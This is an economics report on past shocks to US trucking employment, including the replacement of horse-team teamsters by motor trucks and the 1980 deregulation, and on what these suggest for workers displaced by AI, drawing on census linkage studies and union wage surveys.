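# What past shocks to trucking employment predict about workers displaced by AI

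## Truck driving jobs and the shocks they have been through

Truck drivers move most of the freight that travels within the United States, and over the past century their occupation has changed several times in ways they did not choose. Motor trucks replaced horse teams in the 1910s and 1920s. Congress opened interstate trucking to competition in 1980, some of the big unionised carriers later went bankrupt, and federal licence rules have recently forced drivers out of the job. Several companies are now developing driverless trucks. This history may offer hints about what will happen to workers whose jobs artificial intelligence may take.

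### Who drives, and on what terms

Employers had 2,062,040 heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers on their payrolls in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). These drivers earned a median of $28.19 an hour and a mean of $59,710 a year. Employers also had 983,300 light truck drivers, who earned a median of $21.57 an hour, and 409,180 driver/sales workers, who sell as well as deliver and earned a median of $18.64. Past shocks fell mostly on the heavy-truck drivers. The payroll counts leave out self-employed drivers, who held 7 percent of the about 2.2 million heavy-truck jobs in 2024, according to *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* in the Bureau's careers handbook.

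Becoming a truck driver takes only months. Employers usually want a high school diploma. A recruit goes to a truck-driving school or takes a community-college course of three to six months, passes a knowledge test and a road test for the commercial driver's licence, and spends several weeks driving with an experienced driver. The pay is good for that much schooling: the median heavy truck driver earned $57,440 in 2024, against $49,500 across all occupations, though a tenth of drivers earned less than $38,640. The licence is valid at any carrier, so a driver whose employer fails can look for the same work elsewhere. That driver is better placed than someone whose whole occupation is shrinking.

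Drivers also tend to be older than other workers. Their median age was 46.4 in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employed people by detailed occupation and age*), while the median for all employed people was 42.2 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*). About 31 percent of drivers were 55 or over, compared with 23 percent of all workers. The household survey behind these figures groups delivery drivers and driver/sales workers with tractor-trailer drivers, so long-distance drivers could be older or younger than the figures suggest. Age matters because older people are less likely to find work again after losing a job. Among workers who lost a long-held job between 2023 and 2025, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working in January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Displaced Workers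 Summary*, 2026).

### The segments of the industry

For-hire carriers haul other firms' goods, and private carriers haul their own. Walmart and PepsiCo run the two largest private fleets, with more than 11,000 tractors each, according to Phenomenal World's *The Window of Opportunity in Trucking* (2026), an essay urging the Teamsters union to start a new organising drive. For-hire trucking firms employed 900,880 heavy truck drivers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*, or about 44 percent of all heavy truck drivers on payrolls. Most of the others drive for wholesalers, manufacturers, builders and other businesses that move their own goods.

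When a manufacturer sells its trucks and hires a carrier, employment in the trucking industry rises even though no driving jobs have been added. Engel (1998), in *Competition drives the trucking industry*, suspected that this kind of subcontracting explained part of the strong job growth of 1994. Industry totals from the years of deregulation may also include jobs that only moved from other industries.

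Among for-hire carriers, truckload firms take one customer's full trailer from door to door. Less-than-truckload carriers collect small shipments, sort them at a terminal, and send them in mixed trailers to another terminal, where local drivers pick them up for delivery. Anyone with a licence and a tractor can haul full trailers, but small shipments require a network of terminals, which keeps newcomers out. As a result, the top five less-than-truckload carriers take about 40 percent of their segment's revenue, while the top truckload carriers take about 4 percent of theirs, according to Phenomenal World. Truckload freight now makes up 85 to 90 percent of for-hire volume. More than 90 percent of the roughly 580,000 registered interstate carriers have fewer than ten trucks.

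Unions were strongest in the less-than-truckload segment, where firms were large and routes regular. This is one reason averages for "truckers" are misleading. A union driver on a nightly run between two terminals and a new recruit at a truckload carrier have had quite different careers, with different amounts to lose.

Long-distance drivers can be away from home for days or weeks at a time, while local drivers generally sleep at home. Carriers usually pay long-distance drivers by the mile, so they may earn nothing for an hour stuck in traffic. Only between a sixth and a quarter of heavy truck drivers do long-distance truckload work, although that is the popular image of the job. Driverless trucks would most naturally start with this work, because motorway miles are the easiest to automate.

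Company drivers are employees, while owner-operators own or lease their trucks and work as contractors. Many owner-operators lease themselves and their trucks to a larger carrier. Others find loads through brokers, which match shippers with carriers. When freight rates fall, owner-operators lose income until they sell the truck or give up the lease, but nobody lays them off. Official wage figures for the occupation exclude them. This gap matters because contracting grew quickly after deregulation. Engel reports that carriers' leasing of drivers together with their trucks rose by 50 percent between 1986 and 1995.

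### What counts as losing a job

A *displaced worker* is someone who loses an established job because the employer closes, shrinks or abolishes the position, and not through their own conduct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar definition, which covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. A driver whose carrier goes bankrupt is displaced, but one who loses a licence or quits after a pay cut is not. An owner-operator who sells the business does not fit the definition well. Any of these last three may be worse off than a laid-off driver, and layoff counts will mostly miss them.

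A *structural shock* is a lasting change in technology, law or competition that alters demand for an occupation. Recessions are different because the freight comes back. By Engel's figures, trucking and warehousing lost 108,000 jobs in the recession of 1973 to 1975 and had more than recovered them by mid-1979. The end of federal control over trucking prices in 1980 was a structural shock because the old terms never returned.

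*Job tenure* is how long a worker has been with their current employer. A truck driver with twenty years of experience who changed carriers three months ago has a tenure of three months. The median for private-sector workers was 3.5 years in January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025).

*Turnover* is the rate at which workers leave employers, for whatever reason. In the late 1990s Engel put it at 80 to 100 percent a year in large truckload fleets and closer to 15 percent in less-than-truckload fleets. At 100 percent, a carrier with 1,000 drivers has 1,000 departures in a year, but not every driver leaves, because some positions are refilled several times and others never open up. The headline figures on displacement cover only people who had been with their employer for at least three years, 3.3 million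 of them in 2023 to 2025. Another 4.1 million lost jobs they had held for less time. Because turnover is so high, a truckload driver is more likely than most workers to be in this less studied group.

*Rent* is pay above what a worker could get in the next best job. If a union driver earns $36 an hour and the best alternative pays $26, the rent is $10 an hour. A driver who loses the job loses the rent, but competition can also erode it while the driver keeps the job.

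*Earnings loss* is the gap between what a displaced worker earns and what similar workers who kept their jobs earn. Suppose a driver made $60,000 before a terminal closed and makes $52,000 three years later, while pay for drivers at a similar terminal that stayed open rose from $60,000 to $66,000. The driver's pay fell by $8,000, but the earnings loss is $14,000, because the driver would probably have gotten the same raises if the terminal had stayed open.

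### The shocks

| Shock | Date | Cause | What it hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor trucks replace horse teams | 1910s to 1920s | New technology | Demand: fewer teamsters (drivers of horse-drawn wagons), more truck drivers |
| Interstate deregulation | 1980 | Motor Carrier Act | Pay |
| Intrastate deregulation | Mid-1990s | Federal law overriding state control of routes and rates | Pay |
| Carrier closures | 2023 (Yellow) | Bankruptcy of a large unionised less-than-truckload carrier | Jobs at one firm, with little effect on total demand for drivers |
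| Licence rules | 2025 to 2026 | Stricter English-language enforcement and limits on licences for foreign nationals | Supply of drivers |
| Driverless trucks | Now | New technology | Demand, if carriers adopt them widely |

From 1935 to 1980, the federal Interstate Commerce Commission decided who could enter interstate trucking, licensed the routes and set minimum prices. Carriers sheltered from cheaper rivals could afford union wages, and shippers paid for them. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 relaxed those controls, at a time when there were fewer than 20,000 registered interstate carriers. Most states continued to control trucking within their own borders, though Florida stopped in 1980, Maine and Arizona in 1982, and five others later. Federal law ended state control everywhere from 1995.

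After the 1980 deregulation of trucking, drivers' pay fell while the number of jobs grew. Engel reports that for-hire drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, fell by 40 percent between 1978 and 1996, compared with 13 percent for all private-sector workers. Yet the industry gained 586,000 jobs between 1980 and 1994, because cheaper freight increased the amount shipped and so the demand for drivers. A typical driver hurt by deregulation may have kept driving, but for a non-union carrier at much lower pay. Layoff surveys would not have recorded that loss in full.

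The split is less clear than it looks in the table. There was a recession on either side of the 1980 Act, and trucking employment fell by 183,000 between June 1979 and February 1983. Engel could not say how much of that fall was due to the recessions and how much to old carriers shrinking under new competition. Some unionised drivers certainly lost their jobs. Total employment in the industry later grew, but it can grow even while individual drivers leave trucking.

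Labour-saving machines directly affect how many drivers the industry needs, which is roughly the truck miles it runs in a year divided by the miles one driver can cover. If driverless trucks took over a fifth of all truck miles, the need for drivers would fall by a fifth unless cheaper freight brought in more business. Total miles would have to grow by a quarter to keep the number of drivers unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Growth on that scale is possible over a decade or two. But the extra miles could well be local, paid differently and driven from different towns, so an unchanged number of jobs would not mean that the same people had kept them.

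The speed of job losses matters a good deal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 237,600 openings a year for heavy truck drivers over the decade to 2034, roughly a tenth of the workforce. Only about 9,000 of those come from growth, and the rest replace drivers who retire or move to other work. In principle, carriers could therefore cut their driver numbers by several percent a year just by hiring fewer recruits. They might still lay drivers off, because those who leave voluntarily are seldom the long-serving drivers at a terminal that is about to close, and a carrier in bankruptcy does not wait for retirements.

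Closures like Yellow's differ from the other shocks because rival carriers pick up the freight and need drivers to haul it. Long-serving employees lose their seniority and any pay above the market rate that came with the job, so their loss of earnings depends on how much the next carrier pays.

Licence rules, by contrast, cut the number of people allowed to drive, which should raise pay for the remaining drivers but shuts the excluded ones out of the occupation. About 200,000 people hold the "non-domiciled" licences that states issue to foreign nationals, and an estimated 97 percent of them will no longer qualify under a March 2026 rule, according to Phenomenal World. Those drivers lose the portable licence that helps others find new work after an employer goes bankrupt.

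### The evidence

Nobody has followed a large group of displaced truckers through the rest of their working lives. The existing records are partial, and they cover wages better than what happened to individual drivers.

Linked census records show which occupation the same man ended up in from one census to the next, but not what happened in the ten years between. Pay surveys show what drivers earned before and after a change in the law. They mostly sample different people each time, so they describe the occupation but not what happened to those who left it. Layoff counts show how many people lost jobs and how many had found new ones by the survey date, although truckers are a small part of any sample.

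The best measure of earnings loss comes from payroll records, which track the same workers for years before and after a layoff. These records usually lack the worker's occupation, so findings from them about displaced workers in general apply to truck drivers only by analogy. Randomised trials can show whether retraining, job-search help or a wage subsidy makes a difference, because they assign some displaced workers to receive the help and others to go without. Forecasts deal with losses that have not happened yet, as do estimates of *AI exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI systems could do or speed up. An occupation can score high on exposure without losing a single job.

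## Census records from the change from horse teams to motor trucks

Between 1910 and 1930 motor trucks took over local freight in American cities, and the number of men driving horse teams fell by more than half. Of the past shocks to road haulage, this one most resembles the driverless truck, because a machine eliminated drivers' work rather than just changing the terms on which they did it. The original census returns also record names, so researchers can link a teamster in one census to the same man in the next.

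In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai, Lang and Malhotra (2024) linked the census returns from 1900 to 1930 in this way and compared the results with union pay scales. A 2023 draft reported most of the teamster results, along with a shorter study of dressmakers and milliners. Their work starts earlier than most research on technology and jobs, which begins when the machine arrives. It covers the years when workers can see the machine coming and have to decide whether to enter or leave the occupation.

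### A model of a threatened occupation

Each worker in the model works for two periods, one young and one old, and chooses an occupation at the start. Workers differ in how much they dislike the job. Let w be today's wage, w′ the wage a worker expects next period, and d the dislike in money terms, counting whatever the worker gives up by not doing something else. The discount factor δ is what a dollar of pay next period is worth today. A young worker enters the occupation if

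(w − d) + δ(w′ − d) > 0

People enter the job only if today's wage plus the discounted wage they expect next period makes up for disliking the work in both periods. Employers pay less when more people enter.

The occupation goes through three stages, and Cavounidis and colleagues prove how pay and employment rank across them once each stage has settled down.

| Stage | What workers expect | Number of workers | Wage |
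|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | Demand stays high | Highest | Middle |
| Threat ("anticipatory dread") | Demand may collapse in any period | Middle | Highest |
| Aftermath | Demand stays low | Lowest | Lowest |

While the machine is only a threat, employers want as many workers as before, but workers are more reluctant to take the job, so employment falls and the wage rises. When the machine arrives, the wage at first drops below its long-run level, because the people who entered under the threat cannot all leave the occupation.

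Suppose the job has always paid 1 per period and δ is 0.9. The marginal worker, who is only just willing to take the job, needs lifetime pay of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new machine arrives by next period and cuts the wage to 0.5. If the wage otherwise stays at today's level, w, expected lifetime pay is w + 0.9 × (0.7w + 0.3 × 0.5), or 1.63w + 0.135, which equals 1.9 when w is about 1.083. The job must therefore pay about 8 percent more than before to make up for the risk. This extra pay is the *obsolescence rent*.

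The wage would rise by at most 8 percent in this example, because the calculation assumes that employers keep the same number of workers at any wage. In practice they hire fewer when the wage goes up, and the people who stay away are those who disliked the job most, so the marginal worker accepts less. If that person would accept lifetime pay of 1.85, a wage of 1.052 is enough. The chance to change jobs later also reduces the premium. If a young entrant has a 50 percent chance of being free to switch in the second period, after seeing whether the machine has come, the required rise is about 5 percent. If everyone can switch freely, it is zero. Risk aversion would raise the premium, but the model leaves it out by assuming that workers care only about average pay.

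In the example, a worker hit by the shock collects an extra 0.083 in rent in the first period and then loses 0.5 in the second, which is worth 0.45 today. The rent therefore covers less than a fifth of that worker's loss. It makes up for the loss only on average across all workers, including those the shock never hits.

Good pay is therefore an ambiguous sign about an occupation. Lang said in an interview carried by KBIA (2024), a Missouri public radio station, that a job may pay well because people do not expect it to last.

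In the model, an older worker with one period left only has to weigh today's wage against their dislike of the job. Someone who needs at least 1.05 a period to take the job would accept the threatened wage of 1.083 when old, but would refuse it when young because of what may happen later. Young workers therefore stay away while some older workers move in. If enough older workers can switch, the occupation can end up with more of them than it had before anyone expected the machine. The model differs from other theories in predicting that older workers will join a threatened occupation. Many theories explain why the workforce of a declining occupation gets older, but only because recruits stop coming and older workers stay where their skills are worth most.

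### Dating the threat

To test the model, Cavounidis and colleagues had to decide when the threat from trucks began. Thomas Edison predicted in 1895 that city carriages and trucks would eventually all run on motors, and the first commercial buyer received a truck in 1897. But in 1910 Americans had registered only about 10,000 trucks, compared with almost 460,000 cars, and manufacturers were still divided between gasoline and electricity. A 1913 cost comparison in *Scientific American* found that horses could haul half-ton and two-ton loads further on a dollar than gasoline trucks could. Trucks also needed better roads, which local governments had to pay for.

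During the First World War, Britain and France bought American trucks in large numbers, and the United States rushed to design trucks for its own army. After the war, the military sold its surplus trucks to civilians. Truck registrations rose from about 250,000 in 1916 to just over a million in 1920 and about 3.5 million in 1929. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore date the threat to roughly 1910 to 1919 and the shock itself to about 1919.

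Part of the evidence for the starting date is a count of articles about motor trucks in *Scientific American*. The magazine published 11 between 1901 and 1910, only six of them about anything a modern reader would call a truck, and 96 in the following decade. The count is decent evidence of what engineers and businessmen knew, but we can only guess what a twenty-year-old choosing between a wagon and a factory job expected. Newspapers were cautious until the end of the war, and as late as 1915 a Boston paper was still discussing a mixed system of horses and motors.

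### Fewer teamsters, and older ones

From 1910, census coders put teamsters in some industries under "labourers" or "deliverymen", so the standard occupation codes undercount teamsters. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore used the job titles people originally gave. They added anyone whose title contained "team", as well as drivers, wagoners and draymen in the trucking industry, and removed anyone whose title mentioned trucks, motors or stables. Their totals differ from those the Census Bureau published in 1943.

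| Census | Teamsters, study's count | Share of employed men, study's count | Teamsters, official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75% | 361,308 |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% | 443,735 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% | 419,450 |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% | 111,178 |

Both series show a collapse in the 1920s, after trucks had arrived in large numbers. They differ for the 1910s, the decade that matters for the model. The occupation lost 17 percent of its men under the threat of trucks in that decade by the study's count, and about 5 percent by the official count. A small early fall also fits the model, but the size of the anticipation effect depends heavily on how one interprets job titles.

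The trend before 1910 also makes it harder to tell how much of the decline trucks caused. Teamsters' share of employed men fell by about a fifth between 1900 and 1910, when there were almost no trucks on the road, and by only slightly more between 1910 and 1920. Either the threat of trucks was already discouraging recruits, or the share was falling for some other reason that continued into the next decade. Cavounidis and colleagues find that teamsters as a group had begun to age before 1910, which fits either explanation.

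The results by age are stronger because they do not depend on the total. An ageing workforce proves little on its own, since the average age rises when recruits stop coming, even if nobody else changes their behaviour. So Cavounidis and colleagues used the linked returns to calculate two rates at each age. The entry rate is the share of men in other jobs at one census who were teamsters at the next. The retention rate is the share of teamsters still working ten years later who were still teamsters. They divided each rate by its value for 1900 to 1910, so a figure below 100 percent means lower entry or retention than in that decade.

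Men who were 20 in 1910 and 30 in 1920 took up driving horse teams at about 66 percent of the earlier entry rate and stayed in the work at about 80 percent of the earlier retention rate. Both percentages rose with age and exceeded 100 among the oldest men. More older men than before were taking up horse teams in the decade when trucks became a serious prospect, perhaps because they expected to retire before trucks affected their work. During the 1920s, entry and retention fell below their earlier levels at every age, and again fell most among younger men, apart from the very youngest.

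To check whether older men in all occupations were changing jobs less in the 1910s, Cavounidis and colleagues ran the same calculation for general labourers, the largest source of new teamsters and the largest non-farm destination for men who left teaming. Labourers' rates hardly changed with age, apart from a mild upward slope in entry between 1910 and 1920. The comparison is also some evidence against another explanation, that the wartime draft pulled young men out of their jobs and sent some of them home able to drive a truck. The draft took young labourers too, though it would not have drawn them away from horse teams in particular.

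Linking errors are harder to dismiss. Researchers match people between censuses on details such as name, age and birthplace, and sometimes they match the wrong man. Only about one man in a hundred was a teamster, so a teamster matched to the wrong man nearly always appears to have left the trade. If the error rate was the same in each decade, dividing by the 1900 to 1910 exit rate removes most of this problem. Estimates of entry are more vulnerable. A clerk wrongly matched to a stranger of the same age is about as likely to appear as a teamster as any man that age, and among the oldest men that likelihood was higher in 1920 than in 1910. Wrong matches could therefore explain some of the apparent rise in entry among the oldest men, but they could not easily explain the steep fall among the young.

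### Where the leavers went

The table shows the main jobs held in 1930 by men in the study who had been teamsters in 1920 and had since left that work.

| Age in 1930 | Labourer | Farmer | Truck or tractor driver | Manager, proprietor or official | Leavers traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 35 | 15.3% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 19,870 |
| 36 to 45 | 17.8% | 14.5% | 11.2% | 8.1% | 19,010 |
| 46 to 55 | 22.5% | 17.2% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 13,168 |
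| 56 to 65 | 24.9% | 19.0% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 8,269 |

Motor trucks created many jobs that were very similar to the old ones, with the same streets, the same customers, and much of the same loading and unloading. But across all four age groups, only about one in ten of the workers who left the old jobs was driving a truck or tractor in 1930. Nearly twice as many had become labourers, and about half were in occupations not listed in the table.

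Younger leavers were more likely to move to trucks or tractors. Of those aged 26 to 35, 12.8 percent had done so, against 4.9 percent of those aged 56 to 65, who more often went into labouring and farming. In the 1910s, when there were far fewer trucks to drive, the figures were 5.3 and 2.1 percent. Cavounidis and colleagues explain the gap with an earlier model by Cavounidis and Lang. In that model, older workers have fewer years to benefit from learning something new and have already put more into their old skills, so they move to the work closest to what they know. Farming could well be the closest work for a man who had spent thirty years with horses.

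However, older men in general were more likely to end up farming. Among labourers who changed occupation in the 1920s, 11.4 percent of the youngest group and 22.9 percent of the oldest became farmers, an increase with age much like the teamsters'. The loss of horse teams therefore probably did not cause this age pattern. Experience as a teamster does seem to have helped men become truck drivers. Among labourers who changed occupation, 5.6 percent of the youngest group became truck or tractor drivers, less than half the rate for teamsters of that age. In the oldest group, only 0.9 percent of these labourers did, and the gap with teamsters was wider still.

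Some older carriage and hack drivers who lost their work to cars turned to the most familiar alternative, driving horse teams, just before trucks made that work collapse too. The number of carriage and hack drivers fell from 35,000 to 10,000 between 1910 and 1920. Among those who left, the ones who became teamsters were disproportionately older, though they made up less than 1 percent of all new teamsters.

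These figures don't show how much the leavers lost, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940. The farmer category, for example, covers both prosperous owners and struggling tenants. The figures also leave out anyone without a job in 1930, such as a 58-year-old who lost his team in 1924 and never worked again, so the table probably makes the older men's outcomes look better than they were. The returns don't distinguish displaced workers from those who left for something better. A young man who quit in 1921 to drive a truck at higher pay counts as a leaver, just like one whose employer sold the horses.

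### What happened to teamsters' pay

Earnings records for individual teamsters do not exist, so the wage evidence comes from union scales, the weekly rates set in union contracts, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected each year by trade and city. Cavounidis and colleagues used the rates for drivers of two-horse teams in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco from 1913 to 1931. They compared these with rates in seven trades whose pay had been close to teamsters' in the late 1890s: building labourers, carpenters, hod carriers (who carried bricks and mortar), electricians working indoors, painters and two kinds of printing-press feeder. They measured how teamsters' pay changed relative to the other trades, compared with 1913 to 1916, after adjusting for each city's general wage movements in each year and for lasting pay differences between trades within a city.

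Teamsters' relative pay started to rise in 1917 and by 1919 was 8.1 percent above its 1913 to 1916 level, a gain only just distinguishable from chance. It then fell 19.8 percent in a single year, to 12 or 13 percent below that level. It stayed below that level for the rest of the period, though the gap narrowed slightly after 1927. The worked example also uses 8.1 percent, but this is a coincidence, because its numbers are invented.

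The events happened in the order the model implies, but their timing fits it less well. If workers had been wary of the trade since 1910, their wages should already have included the rent in 1913 to 1916, the baseline years. The Bureau collected no teamster rates between 1901 and 1912, so nobody can compare pay under the threat with pay before it. Cavounidis and colleagues think the danger became much more obvious as the decade went on, which would concentrate the rise in the decade's last years. A rise in 1917 also coincides with America's entry into the war.

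They tested the war as a rival explanation. If military cargo had pushed up demand for teamsters, they reasoned, there should have been more freight to move, but railway tonnage was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920 apart from a dip in 1919. That is a fair test for goods that wagons collected from or delivered to railway yards. It does not cover work that never involved the railway, and it does not account for the supply of men. The army and the munitions factories were competing for the same workers, and employers of unskilled men may have had to raise pay faster than employers of craftsmen.

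One of the study's own results supports this. When Cavounidis and colleagues compared teamsters with each trade separately, they found the expected pattern for most trades but not for building labourers, who are among the closest of the seven to teamsters in skill. If the pay of all unskilled men rose relative to that of carpenters and electricians during the war and fell back afterwards, teamsters' pay would have followed much the same path even if nobody had worried about trucks. The drop in 1920 is also hard to interpret, because five of the seven trades were in building, so a good year for builders would have looked like a bad year for teamsters. However, teamsters' pay moved in much the same way relative to the average of all the trades the Bureau surveyed.

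Union scales also did not cover most teamsters. In 1920 the Teamsters union's membership was less than 30 percent of the number of teamsters, and some members did other work. Cavounidis and colleagues argue that the union had to follow the market because so many drivers worked outside it. Its president, Daniel Tobin, wrote in 1915 that many workers were already getting "as much as the industry can afford to pay". Over half the early members were in Chicago, where some of the unions were corrupt or independent of the national body, but leaving Chicago out does not change the results. The scales do not record short weeks or spells without work, which may have increased as merchants bought trucks, and they leave out rural drivers and most cities.

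NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a summary for general readers, presents the pattern as a general rule that employment falls and wages rise when a new technology threatens an industry's jobs. The teamsters' wages are thin evidence for the wage increase, since they show only one rise of 8 percent, in five cities, during and just after a war. The fall in young men's entry is far better established because it rests on linked records from the whole country. The age of an occupation's recruits is likely to be a better guide than their pay to whether workers have lost faith in it.

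### Dressmakers and milliners

The 2023 version has a second case, dressmakers and milliners (hat makers), nearly all of whom were women. In 1900 most American women who bought a dress or a hat had it made in a small shop, usually one owned by a woman. Dressmakers and milliners were 8.2 percent of employed women, and they were more skilled than teamsters. In 1913 an expert milliner earned $10 to $12 a week and a designer $40 to $75, while the driver of a two-horse team earned $10 to $17. Department stores selling ready-made clothes then moved the work into factories. The number of dressmakers and milliners rose from 409,403 in 1900 to 434,791 in 1910, then fell to 234,790 in 1920 and 107,560 by 1940.

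Cavounidis and colleagues treat 1900 to 1910 as the decade when dressmaking and millinery were under threat. During that decade, the share of employed 25-year-old women who were dressmakers or milliners fell from 8.59 to 5.01 percent, while the share among employed women over 55 fell only from 5.27 to 4.82 percent. As with the teamsters, young workers turned away from the work while total employment in it was still holding up.

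The dressmaking case is weaker evidence than the teamsters because it has no consistent pay series and no individual returns from 1890 to use as a baseline, so nobody can tell whether older women were joining the trade or staying in it. The number of employed women in the census also rose by two-thirds in the decade. Young women may have been moving into new kinds of work rather than avoiding an old one, and the shares alone cannot separate the two. An abstract on Chai's *Job Market Paper* page reports that seamstresses and milliners, like teamsters, grew as a share of older workers, but the 2023 figures show a small fall between 1900 and 1910 among dressmakers and milliners over 55. The 2024 version drops the case and examines occupations at risk from computers instead.

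## Pay surveys before and after trucking deregulation

Deregulation, unlike the motor truck, left drivers' work largely unchanged, but it changed the prices carriers could charge and therefore the wages they could pay. The evidence on pay is also much better than it is for the teamsters. By the 1970s the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, recorded truck drivers' earnings and union membership, so economists could compare union and non-union pay before and after the law changed. However, the survey follows each person for little more than a year.

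### How regulation raised drivers' pay

In the 1920s and early 1930s truckers competed hard, freight rates were low and service was irregular. State regulators, business and labour pressed for federal control for ten years before Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, according to *Paying the Toll* (Belzer 1994), a study for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Under the Act a new carrier had to convince the Interstate Commerce Commission that shippers needed a service existing carriers could not provide, and few did. By the late 1970s carriers had $3 billion to $4 billion invested in their operating rights. They would be unlikely to pay that much to enter a market with ordinary profits, which suggests that regulation created rents.

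Regulation also limited price competition. Common carriers, which served any shipper at published rates, mostly set those rates together through associations called rate bureaus. Contract carriers could negotiate private terms, but with no more than eight shippers each. The rules did not apply to private fleets, local haulage within cities, or loads of raw farm produce. Researchers later used drivers in this exempt work as a comparison group, because their jobs were similar but regulation did not protect their employers.

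In a chapter on telecommunications unions, Hendricks and Sassalos describe two ways regulation strengthens a union. It keeps out new firms that the union would have to organise, and it lets existing firms pass higher wages on to their customers. If every trucking company on a route pays the same union scale and charges the same rate, a dollar-an-hour raise costs each company the same amount, and the shippers pay for it.

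The Teamsters used this position to negotiate the National Master Freight Agreement of 1964, which set a nearly uniform wage across the country and at its peak covered between 300,000 and 500,000 workers. By the mid-1960s truckers earned about as much as car and steel workers. *Effect of Deregulation on Labor Markets* (Peoples 2020) describes two groups that the old system excluded. Carriers kept most Black drivers in local work, which paid less than long-distance driving. Owner-operators could not get operating rights of their own, so they could not run as regulated carriers.

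### What changed between 1977 and 1984

The Commission began to loosen its rules before Congress acted. By 1979 it was approving 98 percent of applications for operating rights. It stopped enforcing the limit of eight shippers and let private fleets carry other firms' goods on the return trip. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 mostly wrote these changes into law. An applicant had to show only that the service had a "useful public purpose". Carriers could take the direct route instead of detouring through cities named in their licences, and they could change their rates within a set range without filing a new tariff. After January 1984 the rate bureaus could no longer set prices for shipments that a single carrier handled from start to finish.

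No single date cleanly separates pay before deregulation from pay after it. A study that counts 1979 as a regulated year includes some of the new competition in its baseline and will tend to understate the change in pay. The recessions of 1980 and 1981 to 1982 probably have the opposite effect, making deregulation's effect look larger, because they would have held down pay even without it.

### The union premium in household surveys

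The *union premium* is the percentage by which union pay exceeds the pay of comparable non-union workers. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that this premium fell from 50 percent to less than 30 percent after deregulation. The drop cost union drivers a total of $950 million to $1.6 billion a year, and Rose concluded that they had received more than two thirds of the industry's rents under regulation.

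Rose also checked whether regulation had raised other drivers' pay. Non-union carriers might have paid more to keep the union out, and private fleets might have matched regulated carriers' pay to keep their drivers. If so, deregulation should have lowered pay for both groups, but Rose found no significant effect on either. If non-union pay did not change while the union premium fell from 50 to 30 percent, union pay must have fallen by about 13 percent (1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.87). Hendricks and Sassalos, using Rose's results, put the cut at about 14 percent.

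Hirsch (1988), in *Trucking Regulation, Unionization, and Labor Earnings*, found much the same result in the household survey for 1973 to 1985. Union drivers' average hourly pay, in 1985 dollars, fell about 10 percent, from $12.45 in 1973 to 1978 to $11.15 in 1979 to 1985, according to Engel's summary of Hirsch's work. Non-union drivers' pay followed that of other non-union machine operators and drivers. The union pay premium narrowed mainly in for-hire trucking and in the regions where non-union carriers were most common. This suggests that deregulation was the cause, because a general weakening of American unions would have narrowed the premium in private fleets too.

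The union pay premium was still large in 1985, and Hirsch thought the Teamsters would have had to accept much bigger pay cuts to keep their members' jobs. They kept pay high for the drivers who stayed, while freight moved to non-union carriers.

A later study, Hirsch's *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings* (1993), covers the loss of union members in more detail. It uses all 96 monthly surveys from 1983 to 1990, with more than a thousand for-hire drivers in each year. The share of for-hire drivers in a union fell from about 60 percent in the 1970s to about 25 percent by 1990. The union pay premium fell from about 49 percent to about 35 percent or less (from 0.40 to 0.30 or below in logarithms).

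### Lower premiums or fewer union jobs

Hirsch's figures are enough to calculate how much of the fall in average pay came from smaller premiums and how much from the loss of union jobs. Suppose non-union drivers earn $10 an hour throughout.

| | 1970s | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of for-hire drivers in a union | 60% | 25% |
| Union pay per hour | $14.92 | $13.50 |
| Non-union pay per hour | $10.00 | $10.00 |
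| Average for-hire pay per hour | $12.95 | $10.87 |

Average for-hire pay falls by about 16 percent relative to non-union pay. If only the union premium had changed, the average would have dropped to $12.10, 41 percent of the way to $10.87. If only union membership had changed, it would have dropped to $11.23, 83 percent of the way. The split depends on which change is counted first, because losing a union job lowers pay more when the premium is larger. In either order, the decline in union jobs explains more than half of the fall, and probably closer to three quarters.

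Losses also vary widely around the 16 percent average. In this example, a driver who stays in a union job loses about 10 percent, and a driver who was never in a union loses nothing. A driver who goes from a union job paying $14.92 to an average non-union job loses a third. Most of the decline in the average comes from drivers who made that move, or from recruits who took non-union jobs where an earlier generation would have had union ones. The surveys cannot distinguish drivers who lost good union jobs from recruits who never had them.

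Industry averages fell much more. Engel reports a 40 percent drop in real hourly earnings from 1978 to 1996, which is a drop of about 31 percent relative to private-sector pay. The shift in union premiums and membership accounts for a little under half of that relative drop. Much of the rest probably comes from falling pay at non-union carriers after the mid-1980s, when Hirsch's first study ends. Engel's average also covers a changing group of workers, so it falls when a truckload carrier hires a recruit at the bottom of its pay scale, even though nobody has taken a pay cut.

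Belzer estimates from federal payroll data that non-supervisory workers in trucking lost 26.8 percent of their real annual earnings between 1978 and 1990. That was nearly $6,700 a year in 1982–84 dollars, compared with an average loss of $1,900 for other manufacturing and service workers. He multiplied each year's loss by the number of employees, for a total of $77 billion over twelve years. This total overstates what drivers lost because of deregulation, since it includes people who joined the industry after 1980 and never earned the 1978 wage, and it counts losses that workers elsewhere also suffered. Subtracting what manufacturing workers lost reduces the total to about $56 billion.

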